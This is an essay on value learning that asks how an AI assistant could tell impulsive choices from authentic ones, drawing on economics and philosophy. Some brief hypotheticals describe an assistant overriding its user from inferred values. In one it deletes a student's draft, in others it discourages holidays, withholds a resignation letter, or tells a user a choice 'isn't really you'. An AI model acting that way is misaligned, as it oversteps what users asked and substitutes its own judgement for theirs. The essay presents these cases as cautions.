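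Observed choices may not be enough to tell an impulsive choice from a mistake. Fudenberg and Levine remark that regretting a mistake may look much like regretting an act that one would have avoided if self-control had been easier that day. They judge welfare by the utility of the far-sighted self. This is a normative assumption, and philosophers disagree about whether that self has the better claim to be the real one.

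The dual-self model also implies that it matters where someone makes a decision. Fudenberg and Levine describe a person who decides at a bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. The bank sells nothing tempting, so the person withdraws the amount they would choose if they had no problem with self-control. At the nightclub they spend all of a small cash windfall, though they would have saved most of the same sum if it had gone into their bank account. A learner that accepted this model would give more weight to a career plan made on a quiet Sunday than to a letter written straight after an argument.

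A temptation can change how someone chooses between two other options. Suppose self-control becomes disproportionately harder as the temptation grows, which economists call a convex cost. Someone might then choose broccoli over frozen yoghurt, but switch to the yoghurt when ice cream is also available, because resisting ice cream in favour of broccoli takes too much self-control. A learner that saw only the second choice would wrongly infer that they prefer yoghurt to broccoli. Similarly, an employee who badly wants to storm out might ask for a transfer instead, even though they would ordinarily rather keep their present post.

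### Does mental effort weaken self-control?

If self-control draws on the same mental resources as other tasks, people should give in to temptation more often when their minds are busy. Shiv and Fedorikhin, in *Heart and Mind in Conflict* (1999), asked people to memorise either two or seven digits and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Fudenberg and Levine report that when the real desserts were in view, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. When people saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 percent, and the difference was not significant.

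Later evidence on mental load is mixed. In *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022) repeated an experiment by Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi in which people remembered one digit or eight while choosing between $100 sooner and a larger sum later. Deck and Jahedi had found that the longer number made people slightly more patient, the opposite of what a dual-self model predicts, but their second experiment reversed the result. With 198 participants, Ball and colleagues found no significant effect on patience, even though the longer number made arithmetic harder, which shows that remembering it put some strain on people's minds.

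*Learning From (Failed) Replications* similarly reports that a large effect of mental load on charitable giving did not reappear when the experiment was repeated under the same protocol. Neither of these replications tested the choice between cake and fruit, and the patience task used hypothetical money, which may not have tempted anyone. Still, the evidence is too inconsistent for an assistant to assume that a busy person's choices are more impulsive.

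Mental load might also make people impatient without tempting them. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people appear to discount the future because they forecast it imprecisely. Chen (2021) tested this idea in the student thesis *Cognitive Load and Discounting* and found that people were more impatient about gains than about losses, and that mental load widened the gap, as the theory predicts. One student experiment is weak evidence, but the difference between temptation and imprecise forecasting would matter for how an assistant helps. Someone struggling to imagine life abroad may need a clearer picture of it, which more self-control would not provide.

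### Temptations that do not go away

In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) identified a flaw in models like their earlier one. In these models, the short-sighted self cares about exactly one period, but the models don't specify whether a period is a minute or a month. A commitment can be very valuable if it is made one period before a temptation, but is worthless if made in the same period. The models' predictions therefore depend on how the economist divides up time.

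Their solution was to let the short-sighted self care about the future too, though less than the far-sighted self does. If the far-sighted self weights a reward n periods away by δⁿ, the short-sighted self weights it by (δμ)ⁿ, where μ is less than 1. A reward then becomes gradually less tempting the longer it is delayed.

This also better fits what people say about delayed money. In data collected by Joel Myerson and Leonard Green, people's answers about a hypothetical $1,000 implied an annual interest rate of 132 percent over the first week of delay, about 41 percent between one and six months, and 6.6 percent between 10 and 25 years. The earlier model would predict a single drop in the rate after the first period.

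The revised model treats a temptation that comes once differently from one that is always there. Suppose that giving in is worth S to the short-sighted self but costs the far-sighted self L. A person facing the temptation once resists it if

L > Γ · S

If the same temptation returns in every period until they give in, they resist it only if

L > Γ · S · (1 − δμ)/(1 − δ)

The extra factor is greater than 1 because the person has to keep exerting self-control. If δ is 0.99 and μ is 0.9, the factor is about 11. With Γ = 1, S = 1 and L = 2, the person would refuse the temptation if it came once but give in if it were always available.

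An employee can resign on any working day, so under the model someone could refuse a single offer of voluntary redundancy and later resign without any change in what they value. A learner that modelled only noise and preferences would probably infer that they had changed their mind.

Fudenberg and Levine also wanted their model to make two temptations in quick succession about as hard to resist as two at once, so they added a limited stock of willpower that self-control uses up. This idea came from psychology and has since been heavily disputed. With limited willpower, the best plan can be to resist a constant temptation for a while and then give in. Someone who suddenly resigns after years of steady work could therefore have wanted to stay all along but run out of willpower, or could have wanted to leave all along and been waiting for an occasion.

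What an assistant gains by waiting would depend on how far ahead the short-sighted self looks. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine fitted a dual-self model to evidence about risky and delayed rewards, using a horizon of one day. If the same horizon applied to resignations, asking the person tonight whether to send the letter tomorrow would help. Simply holding the letter overnight would help less, because the relief of resigning would be immediate again by morning.

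Anger is different because it can fade overnight even though the opportunity to resign remains. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's model of addiction fits an angry resignation better. As Fudenberg and Levine describe it, the person sometimes enters a "hot mode" in which they take the drug whether or not their cooler self wants to. Self-control takes no effort in the cool mode and is impossible in the hot one, so what the person does in the hot mode can count as a mistake. To use this model, a learner has to know which mode the person was in. It can't infer the hot mode from the resignation itself without assuming that the resignation was a mistake.

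### Why the right model can still leave values unclear

Skalse and Abate proved that a learner can have the right model of someone's impulses and still be unable to work out what a more patient person with the same rewards should do. The person's reward function can remain too ambiguous even if the learner knows the value of k, the amount of noise and whether the person is naive, and has unlimited data on how they behave in one environment.

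A variation on their gym example shows the problem. Both people below are naive with k = 1, and both usually join the gym and then turn back at the door.

| | Wants to get fit | Likes signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, at the door | −1 | −1 |
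| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

Going home is worth 0 to both of them. Joining and exercising each have the same value for both at the moment of choice, so they behave identically even if their choices are noisy. An assistant could never tell them apart by watching them at this gym, but it should encourage one of them to exercise and leave the other alone.

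One of Skalse and Abate's theorems shows that this problem is very general. It applies to any environment with a fixed limit on its length in which the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one later situation. Suppose the learner replaces the person's discounting with a kind that gives the next step a different weight. Then, for any reward function the person might have, another reward function produces exactly the same behaviour under the person's discounting but different behaviour under the replacement. In the gym example, the next step has a weight of one half, so the theorem would apply to a learner that planned more patiently by giving that step more weight.

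The ambiguity matters when an assistant tries to help someone act less impatiently, which is the main reason to model their impatience. It does no harm when a learner only predicts what the same person will do at the same gym.

The proof concerns one environment at a time, so observing the person in other environments could help. For example, if they would pay for the benefits of exercise without having to exercise, they must value those benefits. If someone resigns, it might be useful to know whether they would still want to leave if leaving brought no immediate relief. An assistant could ask, but it would then rely on the person's answer to a hypothetical question.

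In practice, the learner would not know which model was right. For example, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied gym members who were slow to cancel their memberships and attributed the delay partly to naive discounting. Fudenberg and Levine replied that the members could have misjudged how unpleasant the gym would be or how much good it would do them. They thought such errors were more likely than errors about one's own impulsiveness, because people have had more chances to observe how impulsive they are.

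Skalse and Abate (2025) were the first to study how much about rewards can be inferred from hyperbolic behaviour. Biechy and colleagues (2026) added a different kind of limit with their result on misperceived outcomes.

### What happens when the learner has the wrong model

A designer could let the learner find a model of bias in the data instead of choosing one in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around small grids to collect rewards. Some were rational, some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and others were short-sighted or misjudged probabilities. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner had to infer their rewards. A perfect planner then acted on the inferred rewards, and the learner's score was the share of the maximum possible reward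 that the planner collected.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning a bias without any assumptions, so the researchers tried two assumptions weaker than a fixed model. One was that the learner knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, where it could study the person's biases. The other was that the person was close to rational, so the learner started from a rational planner and adjusted it. Both required people to plan the same way in similar situations.

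| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learn the biases from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Start near rationality and adjust | 86% |
| Learn rewards and biases together with no starting point | 3% |

The approach with the lowest score was also very good at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72 percent of a rational person's actions, compared with 64 percent for the next best approach. This supports Christiano's warning about predictive accuracy. The learner found a combination of planner and rewards that reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were almost useless as a guide to what the person wanted.

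For noisy, naive discounters, a learner that studied the biases in grids with known rewards scored 98.5 percent, compared with 77 percent for one that assumed noisy rationality. But the learner had to plan with a neural network, which was less accurate than an exact planner. When the person was rational, an exact planner scored 98 percent and the approaches that learned biases scored about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that, in their experiments, this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. They recommended a compromise between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of how people go wrong.

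Assuming a model of how people choose can hurt when the model is wrong. The exact planner assumed that people choose without noise, and its score fell from 98 percent to 9 percent when a rational person chose noisily. Adding a bias to the model does not remove this danger. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, starts it a month early expecting two weeks of work, and still misses the deadline after working late into the night. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

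The learner could make a similar mistake about the resignation. Suppose the person quit because they wrongly believed a friend had found them a job, but the learner assumes they gave in to temptation. It might conclude that they crave relief from work and start guarding them against that temptation, for instance by discouraging holidays, when correcting the false belief would have been enough.

Learning biases from examples would also be harder for resignations than for grids. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone who buys shoes on impulse may be careful about jobs. The approach that scored best also needs many decisions for which the designer already knows what the person wanted, and few people have made even ten decisions as large as leaving a country.

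### Separating goals from false beliefs

Some work models false beliefs instead of temptation. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers a learner that shows people pairs of short sequences of events and asks which they prefer. In the paper's example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. Someone who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot out on the right might prefer a step to the left as a shortcut. A learner that assumes people's beliefs are correct would infer that the left edge is itself rewarding.

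Marklund and Van Roy give each sequence a score with two parts:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The rewards r cover what happens during the sequence, and V is how well the person expects things to go after it ends in situation s_T. V can be wrong. In the treasure example, the learner would give the left edge a high V because the person thinks the treasure is close, but it would not give the edge a high reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a person's choices fit this form and two assumptions about their preferences hold, the recovered rewards will rank complete futures as the person would, even if the person's expectations were false.

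The person who believed in the friend's job offer would assign a high V to arriving abroad. Once the learner was told that the job did not exist, it could drop that expectation and keep what it had learned about the kind of work the person wanted. But it would need many comparisons to separate r from V, and a single resignation reflects both.

The method also doesn't model temptation. It assumes people compare whole futures with almost no discounting, so if they prefer a sequence because its reward comes sooner, the learner has to attribute this to their goals or expectations. If an employee resigned for an afternoon's relief, knowing exactly what would follow, the learner might infer that they wanted a life without work or had misjudged what leaving would bring.

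## What makes a sudden choice a person's own?

A model of impulses may predict that someone will resign on an angry afternoon and stay on a calm morning, but the prediction does not show which choice is the person's own. Here a mistake is a choice that goes against what the person cares about. Economists and philosophers disagree about how to determine what a person cares about, and some doubt that there is always an answer.

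### How the far-sighted self became the true self

Many economists side with the far-sighted self. Their usual model of impatience simplifies hyperbolic discounting by giving everything in the future one extra discount. At time t, the person acts to maximise

u_t + b · (δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

where u is the utility in each period, δ is ordinary patience, and b, which lies between 0 and 1, is the extra discount. Economists predict behaviour with b below 1, then judge the person's welfare with b set to 1. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, called this standard practice and thought their colleagues had adopted it too casually. If choices reveal preferences, the choices that people make in the moment have a claim too.

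Bernheim and Rangel justified favouring a person's far-sighted judgement by treating the person as a series of daily selves and pooling their preferences, as one might for a group of voters. Only Tuesday's self gives Tuesday extra weight over Wednesday. With enough selves, each one's influence shrinks towards zero, so the pooled judgement comes close to the far-sighted one.

This argument would favour resigning if the person had been putting it off only because the unpleasant part came first. But pooling assumes that the person's selves at other times should have about as much say over Tuesday as the self who lives through it. The equation is also consistent with the opposite account, in which people live best in the moment and go wrong by overthinking their plans.

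### The inner rational agent

Judging impulses by far-sighted preferences is one form of what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. When someone's choices conflict, an economist using this method treats some of them as errors. The economist reconstructs what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and measures welfare by those preferences.

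In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this treats people as if a perfectly rational agent were trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the faults in detail, but nobody has described the agent's psychology.

Their objection draws on cases where people are clearly inconsistent but it is unclear which choice is wrong. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the higher value is too high or the lower one too low. Similarly, if someone resigns in the afternoon but would have chosen to stay that morning, the inconsistency doesn't show which choice is the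 mistake.

Purification is supposed to settle such cases by working out what people would choose if their reasoning had no limits. Infante and colleagues test this by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasoning does not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health, he has no ranking of cake and fruit. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it.

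If rational agents were required to have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner could invent one, but an imaginary person's arbitrary ranking would reveal nothing about Joe. Likewise, a perfectly informed version of the person with the one-way ticket would know the visa rules and the rents abroad, but might still be unable to rank adventure against security and let one afternoon's anger decide.

Reflection can remove an inconsistency without showing which choice was wrong. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, his first preference implies

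0.11 · U($500,000) > 0.10 · U($2.5 million)

and his second implies the reverse. Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, decided that he favoured the safer option, and reversed his second preference. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had found a third way to ask the question and trusted his answer to that one more. Someone thinking about resigning could ask "Would I apply for this job today?" and "Would I give up this salary to live abroad?" and answer no to both.

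When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more has probably made a mistake. This judgment is uncontroversial because everyone can rank the prices without knowing anything about the customer, which isn't possible when comparing the lives a person might lead.

### Can purification do without the inner agent?

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned whether the critics had shown that purified preferences lack a psychological basis. In his example, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to say that Joe really prefers fruit, without assuming an agent inside him.

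Infante and colleagues add detail to Joe in their answer, *'On the Econ within'* (2016). He also values small pleasures, and although he thinks resoluteness is a virtue, he believes life should leave room for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, he weighs all this and takes the cake. In front of the mirror, looking at his waistline, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and had to take the fruit, he would have regretted that in the cafeteria.

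Somebody has to decide that Joe at the mirror, rather than Joe in the cafeteria, is the real one. Joe can't settle this by saying where he is most himself, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it. An assistant that asks "Is this really you?" on the angry afternoon and again the next morning could get opposite answers, both sincere.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, later agreed with the critics about Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose proposals for steering people towards better choices had prompted much of the dispute. He describes a friend, Mary, who is close to diabetic. She took a second helping of chocolate mousse one evening and regretted it the next morning. The Mary who abstains may be the authentic one, but Hausman points out that Mary could equally be a repressed epicure who has not yet overcome an ascetic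 upbringing.

He now calls the mousse a mistake because eating that much of it generally harms people, whatever Mary's true preferences are. Such rules of thumb can justify putting fruit at the front of the counter, since anyone who wants cake can still take it. But they rely on what is usually good for people instead of what Mary cares about. "Don't resign without another job" may be sound advice for most employees, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular resignation was authentic.

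Another defence of purification keeps the person's own attitudes as the standard, but requires only that they be coherent. It uses the philosopher John Broome's idea of structural rationality, which concerns how a person's beliefs and intentions relate to each other, regardless of how they came about. For example, someone is structurally irrational if they intend to reach a goal, believe that a step within their power is necessary for it, and do not intend to take that step. Purified preferences are then the ones the person would have after the fewest changes needed to make their attitudes coherent. This defence does not depend on assuming that a coherent person already exists inside the real one.

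Suppose the person intends to buy a flat, believes that this requires keeping the job, and intends to resign. They could become coherent by giving up either the resignation or the flat, and since each takes one change, the method produces a tie. Its defenders can break ties with general knowledge about welfare, such as the fact that financial security tends to be good for people. In this case, however, knowledge supplied by the observer would decide the whole outcome.

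Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains why purified preferences are hard to locate. If they are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who knew everything might have no desire to read, but that would not justify taking books away from someone who still has things to learn.

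Thoma's solution starts with people's desires about features of their lives, such as seeing new places or having friends nearby. People combine these desires into a preference between whole options only when they have to choose. They can make a mistake if they misunderstand how an option would serve their desires. If they understand the options and still choose differently in different settings, their desires may be too imprecise to rank the options, in which case neither leaving nor staying would be their true preference.

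A value learner that gives every option a single number cannot represent options that can't be ranked against each other, because any two numbers can be ranked. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* offers little hope of a general method for purifying preferences, that is, recovering people's true preferences from their behaviour. Purification requires assuming that true preferences do not vary with context, which is hard to justify when people's behaviour does.

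Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could more modestly describe their work as regularisation, or tidying up data so that a model can use them. The same description suits a value learner that fits a reward function to someone's choices. The fitted rewards may be useful even if they don't correspond to anything the person had in mind.

### Frankfurt on endorsing a desire

Philosophers have asked what makes a desire someone's own. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Someone may crave a drug but want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt compared this unwilling addict with a willing one, who is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Both take the drug, but only the willing addict endorses the desire to take it.

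On this view, the resignation is the person's own if they want to be moved by the urge to leave, however sudden the decision. Someone who has wished for years to be bolder may welcome the urge immediately, but a person who fears their own temper may disown it even while dictating the letter. An assistant could learn more by asking whether they want to act on the urge than by asking whether they feel it.

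Gary Watson raised the main objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about a desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. If its authority comes from a third desire that endorses it, the same problem arises for that desire. Frankfurt replied that people can commit themselves to a desire decisively, and in later work he said they can be wholehearted about it, with no wish to question it further. This explains how the series ends, but a person can stop questioning too early. Someone brought up to believe that only idlers leave secure jobs might wholeheartedly reject a wish that matters a great deal to them.

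### Arpaly on acting against one's own judgement

Nomy Arpaly gives such rejected wishes more weight. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and that he ought to turn Jim in. When Huck gets the chance, he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit. Over their time together he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, and he responds to this even though he would never cite it as a moral reason. His action expresses what he cares about better than his considered judgement does.

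Another of Arpaly's examples resembles the resignation. Emily believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but becomes restless and sad. The research does not suit her talents, and the people who thrive in the programme are very unlike her. She notices these things every day but leaves them out when she deliberates. One day she quits on an impulse. She calls herself lazy and irrational, but also feels a relief she cannot explain.

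Arpaly thinks Emily acted rationally, because her feelings were responding to good reasons to leave. Her choice would probably count as a failure of will on an account that relied on endorsement. If Arpaly is right, the resigning employee might be acting on years of evidence about the job, even if they can only say "I just knew."

It is hard to tell Emily from someone who quits because they slept badly. Both may feel restless, and neither can give a good explanation. Emily's restlessness should fade if the research changed to suit her, while someone in a bad mood might feel restless in any job. But nobody can test this on the afternoon she resigns. Arpaly accepts that an account of when people act rationally need not give them instructions they can follow, though an assistant asked to send the resignation letter would need such instructions.

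An observer can credit almost any impulse with hidden good reasons, or refuse to. Most modern readers are glad that Huck protects Jim, which makes it easy for them to believe that the impulse came from his better self.

### Choices that settle or change what someone cares about

Frankfurt's and Arpaly's accounts help most when the person already cares more about one of the options. A person who is indifferent can only pick arbitrarily. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser defend this as rational when taking neither option would be worse, as it is for the proverbial donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay.

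Picking describes choices between sweets better than choices between careers. If staying in a job and leaving it were equally good, a £100 bonus for staying should settle the matter, but most people torn between the two would remain torn. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), concludes from cases like this that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She thinks people can then commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. A resignation of this kind would partly create the value it expresses, so for a value learner it would count as a real change in what the person wants.

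In the big decisions that Ullmann-Margalit calls opting, people know that the choice will transform them and that they can't undo it, and they keep thinking about the life they turned down. She contrasts this with drifting, in which people go on from day to day and end up in a way of life without deciding on it. Because people can drift, a long career is weaker evidence of what a person values. Someone who stayed in a job for ten years may never have chosen it, so resigning could be their first real decision about it.

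Moving abroad may change a person less completely than fatherhood changed the man who had feared becoming boring. Most people who move keep many of their friends, tastes and loyalties, and they can judge the move by what has stayed the same.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and that these experiences may also change what people want. Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Existing vampires all recommend it, but a human cannot know beforehand what it would be like, and would judge it afterwards with a vampire's preferences. Under standard decision theory, people should compare how good each outcome would be for them. Paul argues that they cannot make this comparison by imagining a transformative experience.

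Someone who has never lived abroad may be in this position to some degree. They may say "I just knew", but they could hardly have known what the new life would be like. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. A sudden departure could authentically express that wish, even if the person later hates living abroad.

Critics answer that people can learn from others. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that people can use evidence about those who have had an experience to estimate how they would value it themselves, and can give some weight to the values they are likely to acquire. An assistant could supply this evidence. Paul worries that a person who relies only on such evidence no longer decides from their own point of view. It would still help with practical questions about moving, such as how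 long it usually takes to find work.

### What people call authentic

People's own moral views affect which part of someone else they see as the real one. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe showed this in three studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). They asked participants whether a person's changed behaviour came from that person's true self. Participants said so more often when they thought the change was for the better. In another study, liberals and conservatives judged changes on which their values differ, and each group tended to attribute the behaviour it approved of to the true self.

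The last study tested whether people simply identify the true self with feelings, or with beliefs. One character, Mark, believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see the attraction as his true self. If liberals simply thought feelings were more authentic than beliefs, they should also have favoured feelings when a character accepted homosexuality in principle but felt uneasy about it. Newman and colleagues found that the moral content of the attitude mattered whether it was a feeling or a belief.

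These results do not refute the idea of a true self, and most people may care, deep down, about being good. But when two groups give opposite answers about the same man, at least one must be wrong if there is a right answer. The results may also exaggerate the effect, since participants had little to go on but brief descriptions of strangers. A friend who knew Mark well would have more evidence, though moral views could also affect how the friend interpreted it.

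People also differ in when they feel authentic. *True to Which Self?* (2019), by Michail Kokkoris, Erik Hoelzl and Carlos Alós-Ferrer, measured how far people prefer to rely on reason or on feelings when they make decisions, and how satisfied they were after resisting temptation or giving in. Resisting was less satisfying for people who rely on feelings than for people who rely on reason, and the difference was related to how true to themselves they felt. A rule that the restrained self is the real one would therefore misdescribe many people's experience of their own choices. But feeling authentic is weak evidence of being authentic. The employee who storms out may feel authentic that afternoon and think differently the next morning.

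### Training a system on judgements of authenticity

The findings of Newman and colleagues suggest that a value learner trained on people's labels of sudden choices as authentic or mistaken would partly learn what the raters admire. Paying people for such labels may therefore not let a designer avoid the philosophical question.

Suppose 100 raters read about two employees who resign in the same words and mood, with the same savings. The first is leaving to nurse a dying parent and the second to play poker. If 80 raters call the first resignation authentic and only 30 call the second authentic, a machine that learns to follow the majority will send the first employee's resignation letter and hold the second's. Yet the poker player may have wanted that life for years, and the carer may be acting on a moment's guilt.

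Hiring more raters would reduce random disagreement but not a bias that most of them share. If the pool leaned towards one set of moral or political views, the learner would apply those views to everyone else and label the result as what each person really wants. This is harder to notice than open disapproval, and harder to dispute. A user who is told that quitting to play poker "isn't really you", rather than that it is foolish, has to argue about their own identity with a system that learned the answer from strangers.

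The designer could ask raters separately whether they approve of each choice, then look for differences in the authenticity labels that approval does not explain. This would expose some of the bias, but correcting fully for approval could also remove real information. If a rater knows that someone has always been devoted to their parents, that devotion is good evidence that leaving to nurse one of them is authentic, but the rater is also likely to admire the devotion.

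If people labeled their own choices, the labels would depend less on strangers' morals. But this would bring back Joe's problem, because someone's view of their own true self can change between standing in the cafeteria and looking in the mirror. A designer who collected labels only the next morning, when people were calm, would have favored the later view before training began.

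## Do fast or unexplained choices say less about what someone values?

Fast choices and choices people can't explain are not, in general, worse evidence of what they value than other choices. People decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, but also when they take little care. A learner has to distinguish these cases before it can use speed as evidence. Here a mistake means choosing the option the person values less at the time.

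### The drift-diffusion model

The standard psychological model of quick choices between two options is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person builds up evidence until they have enough to choose. If they are deciding whether to leave or stay, a running total of the evidence starts at zero. Thoughts in favour of leaving raise it, thoughts in favour of staying lower it, and random noise moves it in both directions. The person leaves if the total reaches a threshold, a, and stays if it reaches −a.

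The number a is the decision threshold, which measures how much evidence the person gathers before choosing. The average speed at which evidence builds for the better option is v, and economists usually interpret it as the difference in value between the two options. If the noise has a standard size of 1, the person chooses the option they value more with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

and takes an average time of

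T = (a/v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is noisy rationality again, with 2a in place of the rationality parameter β. In this model, then, a person with a low β is someone who decides on little evidence.

| | v | a | Chooses the option they value more | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, careful | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
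| Weak preference, careful | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Weak preference, hasty | 0.2 | 0.3 | 53% | 0.09 |

A careful person decides about twice as fast when their preference is strong as when it is weak. But the hasty person is faster than either, and picks the option they prefer only slightly more often than chance. If a learner assumed that everyone had a threshold of 1 and used only average decision times, it would estimate the hasty person's preference strength, v, at about 11 instead of 0.2.

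The model also implies that, if v and a stay fixed, the time someone takes is statistically independent of which option they choose. A person's quick answers to a given question are therefore exactly as reliable as their slow answers to it. Slow answers are more often mistaken overall, but only because hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes.

Experiments do not always fit this basic version, because mistakes on difficult tasks are often faster than correct answers, as Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) note in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. Psychologists account for this by letting the running total start at a random point instead of at zero. An employee whose manager insulted them at lunch might similarly start the afternoon close to the threshold for leaving, and could then resign quickly even if most of their later thoughts favoured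 staying.

### Does speed mark an impulse?

Dual-process theories, which Daniel Kahneman popularized, distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. The economist Ariel Rubinstein similarly used response times to separate instinctive choices in games from reasoned ones. On this view, a decision to resign made in two minutes is probably an impulse, but under the drift-diffusion model it could reflect a strong preference.

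Ian Krajbich and colleagues argued in 2015 that researchers cannot tell from speed alone whether a choice is intuitive. They showed that selfish choices could be faster or slower than generous ones, depending on the amounts of money at stake. If selfishness were simply the intuitive response, selfish choices should have been faster throughout. The results make more sense if people choose quickly whenever they find one option clearly more attractive.

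However, Frankfurt's unwilling addict might also reach for the drug quickly and almost every time, so the fitted v would be high even though the addict does not endorse the craving. Similarly, a learner could measure exactly how much someone wanted to quit their job on an angry afternoon and still not know whether to send the resignation letter.

### Recovering preferences from response times

Response times can help a learner distinguish a preference from noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that lopsided noise can lead someone to usually choose an option they don't prefer.

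Suppose an assistant asks an employee on 100 days whether they would rather stay or leave. On 70 days, staying is worth 1 unit more to them than leaving, and on the other 30, leaving is worth 4 units more. They answer "stay" on most days, but averaged over all 100 days, leaving is worth half a unit more, which the answers alone would not show.

The times could reveal it, because people tend to answer faster when the difference in value is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test. Let p be the share of occasions on which the person chooses x over y, and let F(x)(t) be the share of their x choices that take no longer than t. The person must value x at least as much as y if

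F(y)(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) · F(x)(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p simplifies the test. If the person chose x at least as often as the alternative within every time limit, they value x at least as much. The employee's 70 "stay" answers would pass if they outnumbered the "leave" answers at every time limit, but would fail if, say, 20 of the 25 answers given within two seconds were "leave". The learner could then draw no conclusion about which option the employee prefers.

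This test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, and it recovers every preference correctly when the basic drift-diffusion model generated the data. If the noise is also assumed to be symmetric, the learner can use response times to infer preferences between options the person has never compared. If someone quickly chooses staying over moving to Oslo, but slowly chooses staying over moving to Lisbon, then Lisbon must be closer to staying in value, so they prefer Lisbon to Oslo. Real response times vary, so the learner has to compare particular percentiles. For an option the person chooses 80 percent of the time, it would use the response time within which the fastest quarter of those choices fall.

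The method still assumes that the average over all occasions is the person's real preference, so the 30 days on which the employee wanted to leave count in full, even if the employee was in a bad temper on every one of them. It also assumes that a quick answer always indicates a larger difference in value than a slow one. If anger made the employee answer carelessly, a quick "leave" could reflect only a weak preference.

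Even when a choice pattern isn't noise, the person may not stand by it. Savage's inconsistent choices between gambles, which he reversed on reflection, are an example of the common consequence effect. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, found that noise could not explain this effect in new experimental data. So Savage's first answers may have expressed a real preference, even though he decided they were an error.

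### Response times in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers want response times mainly because a choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping a product is probably more interested in it than one who skips it immediately.

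Their method scores each choice as 1 for one option and −1 for the other, then divides the average score by the average time. Under the drift-diffusion model, this gives

average choice / average time = v/a

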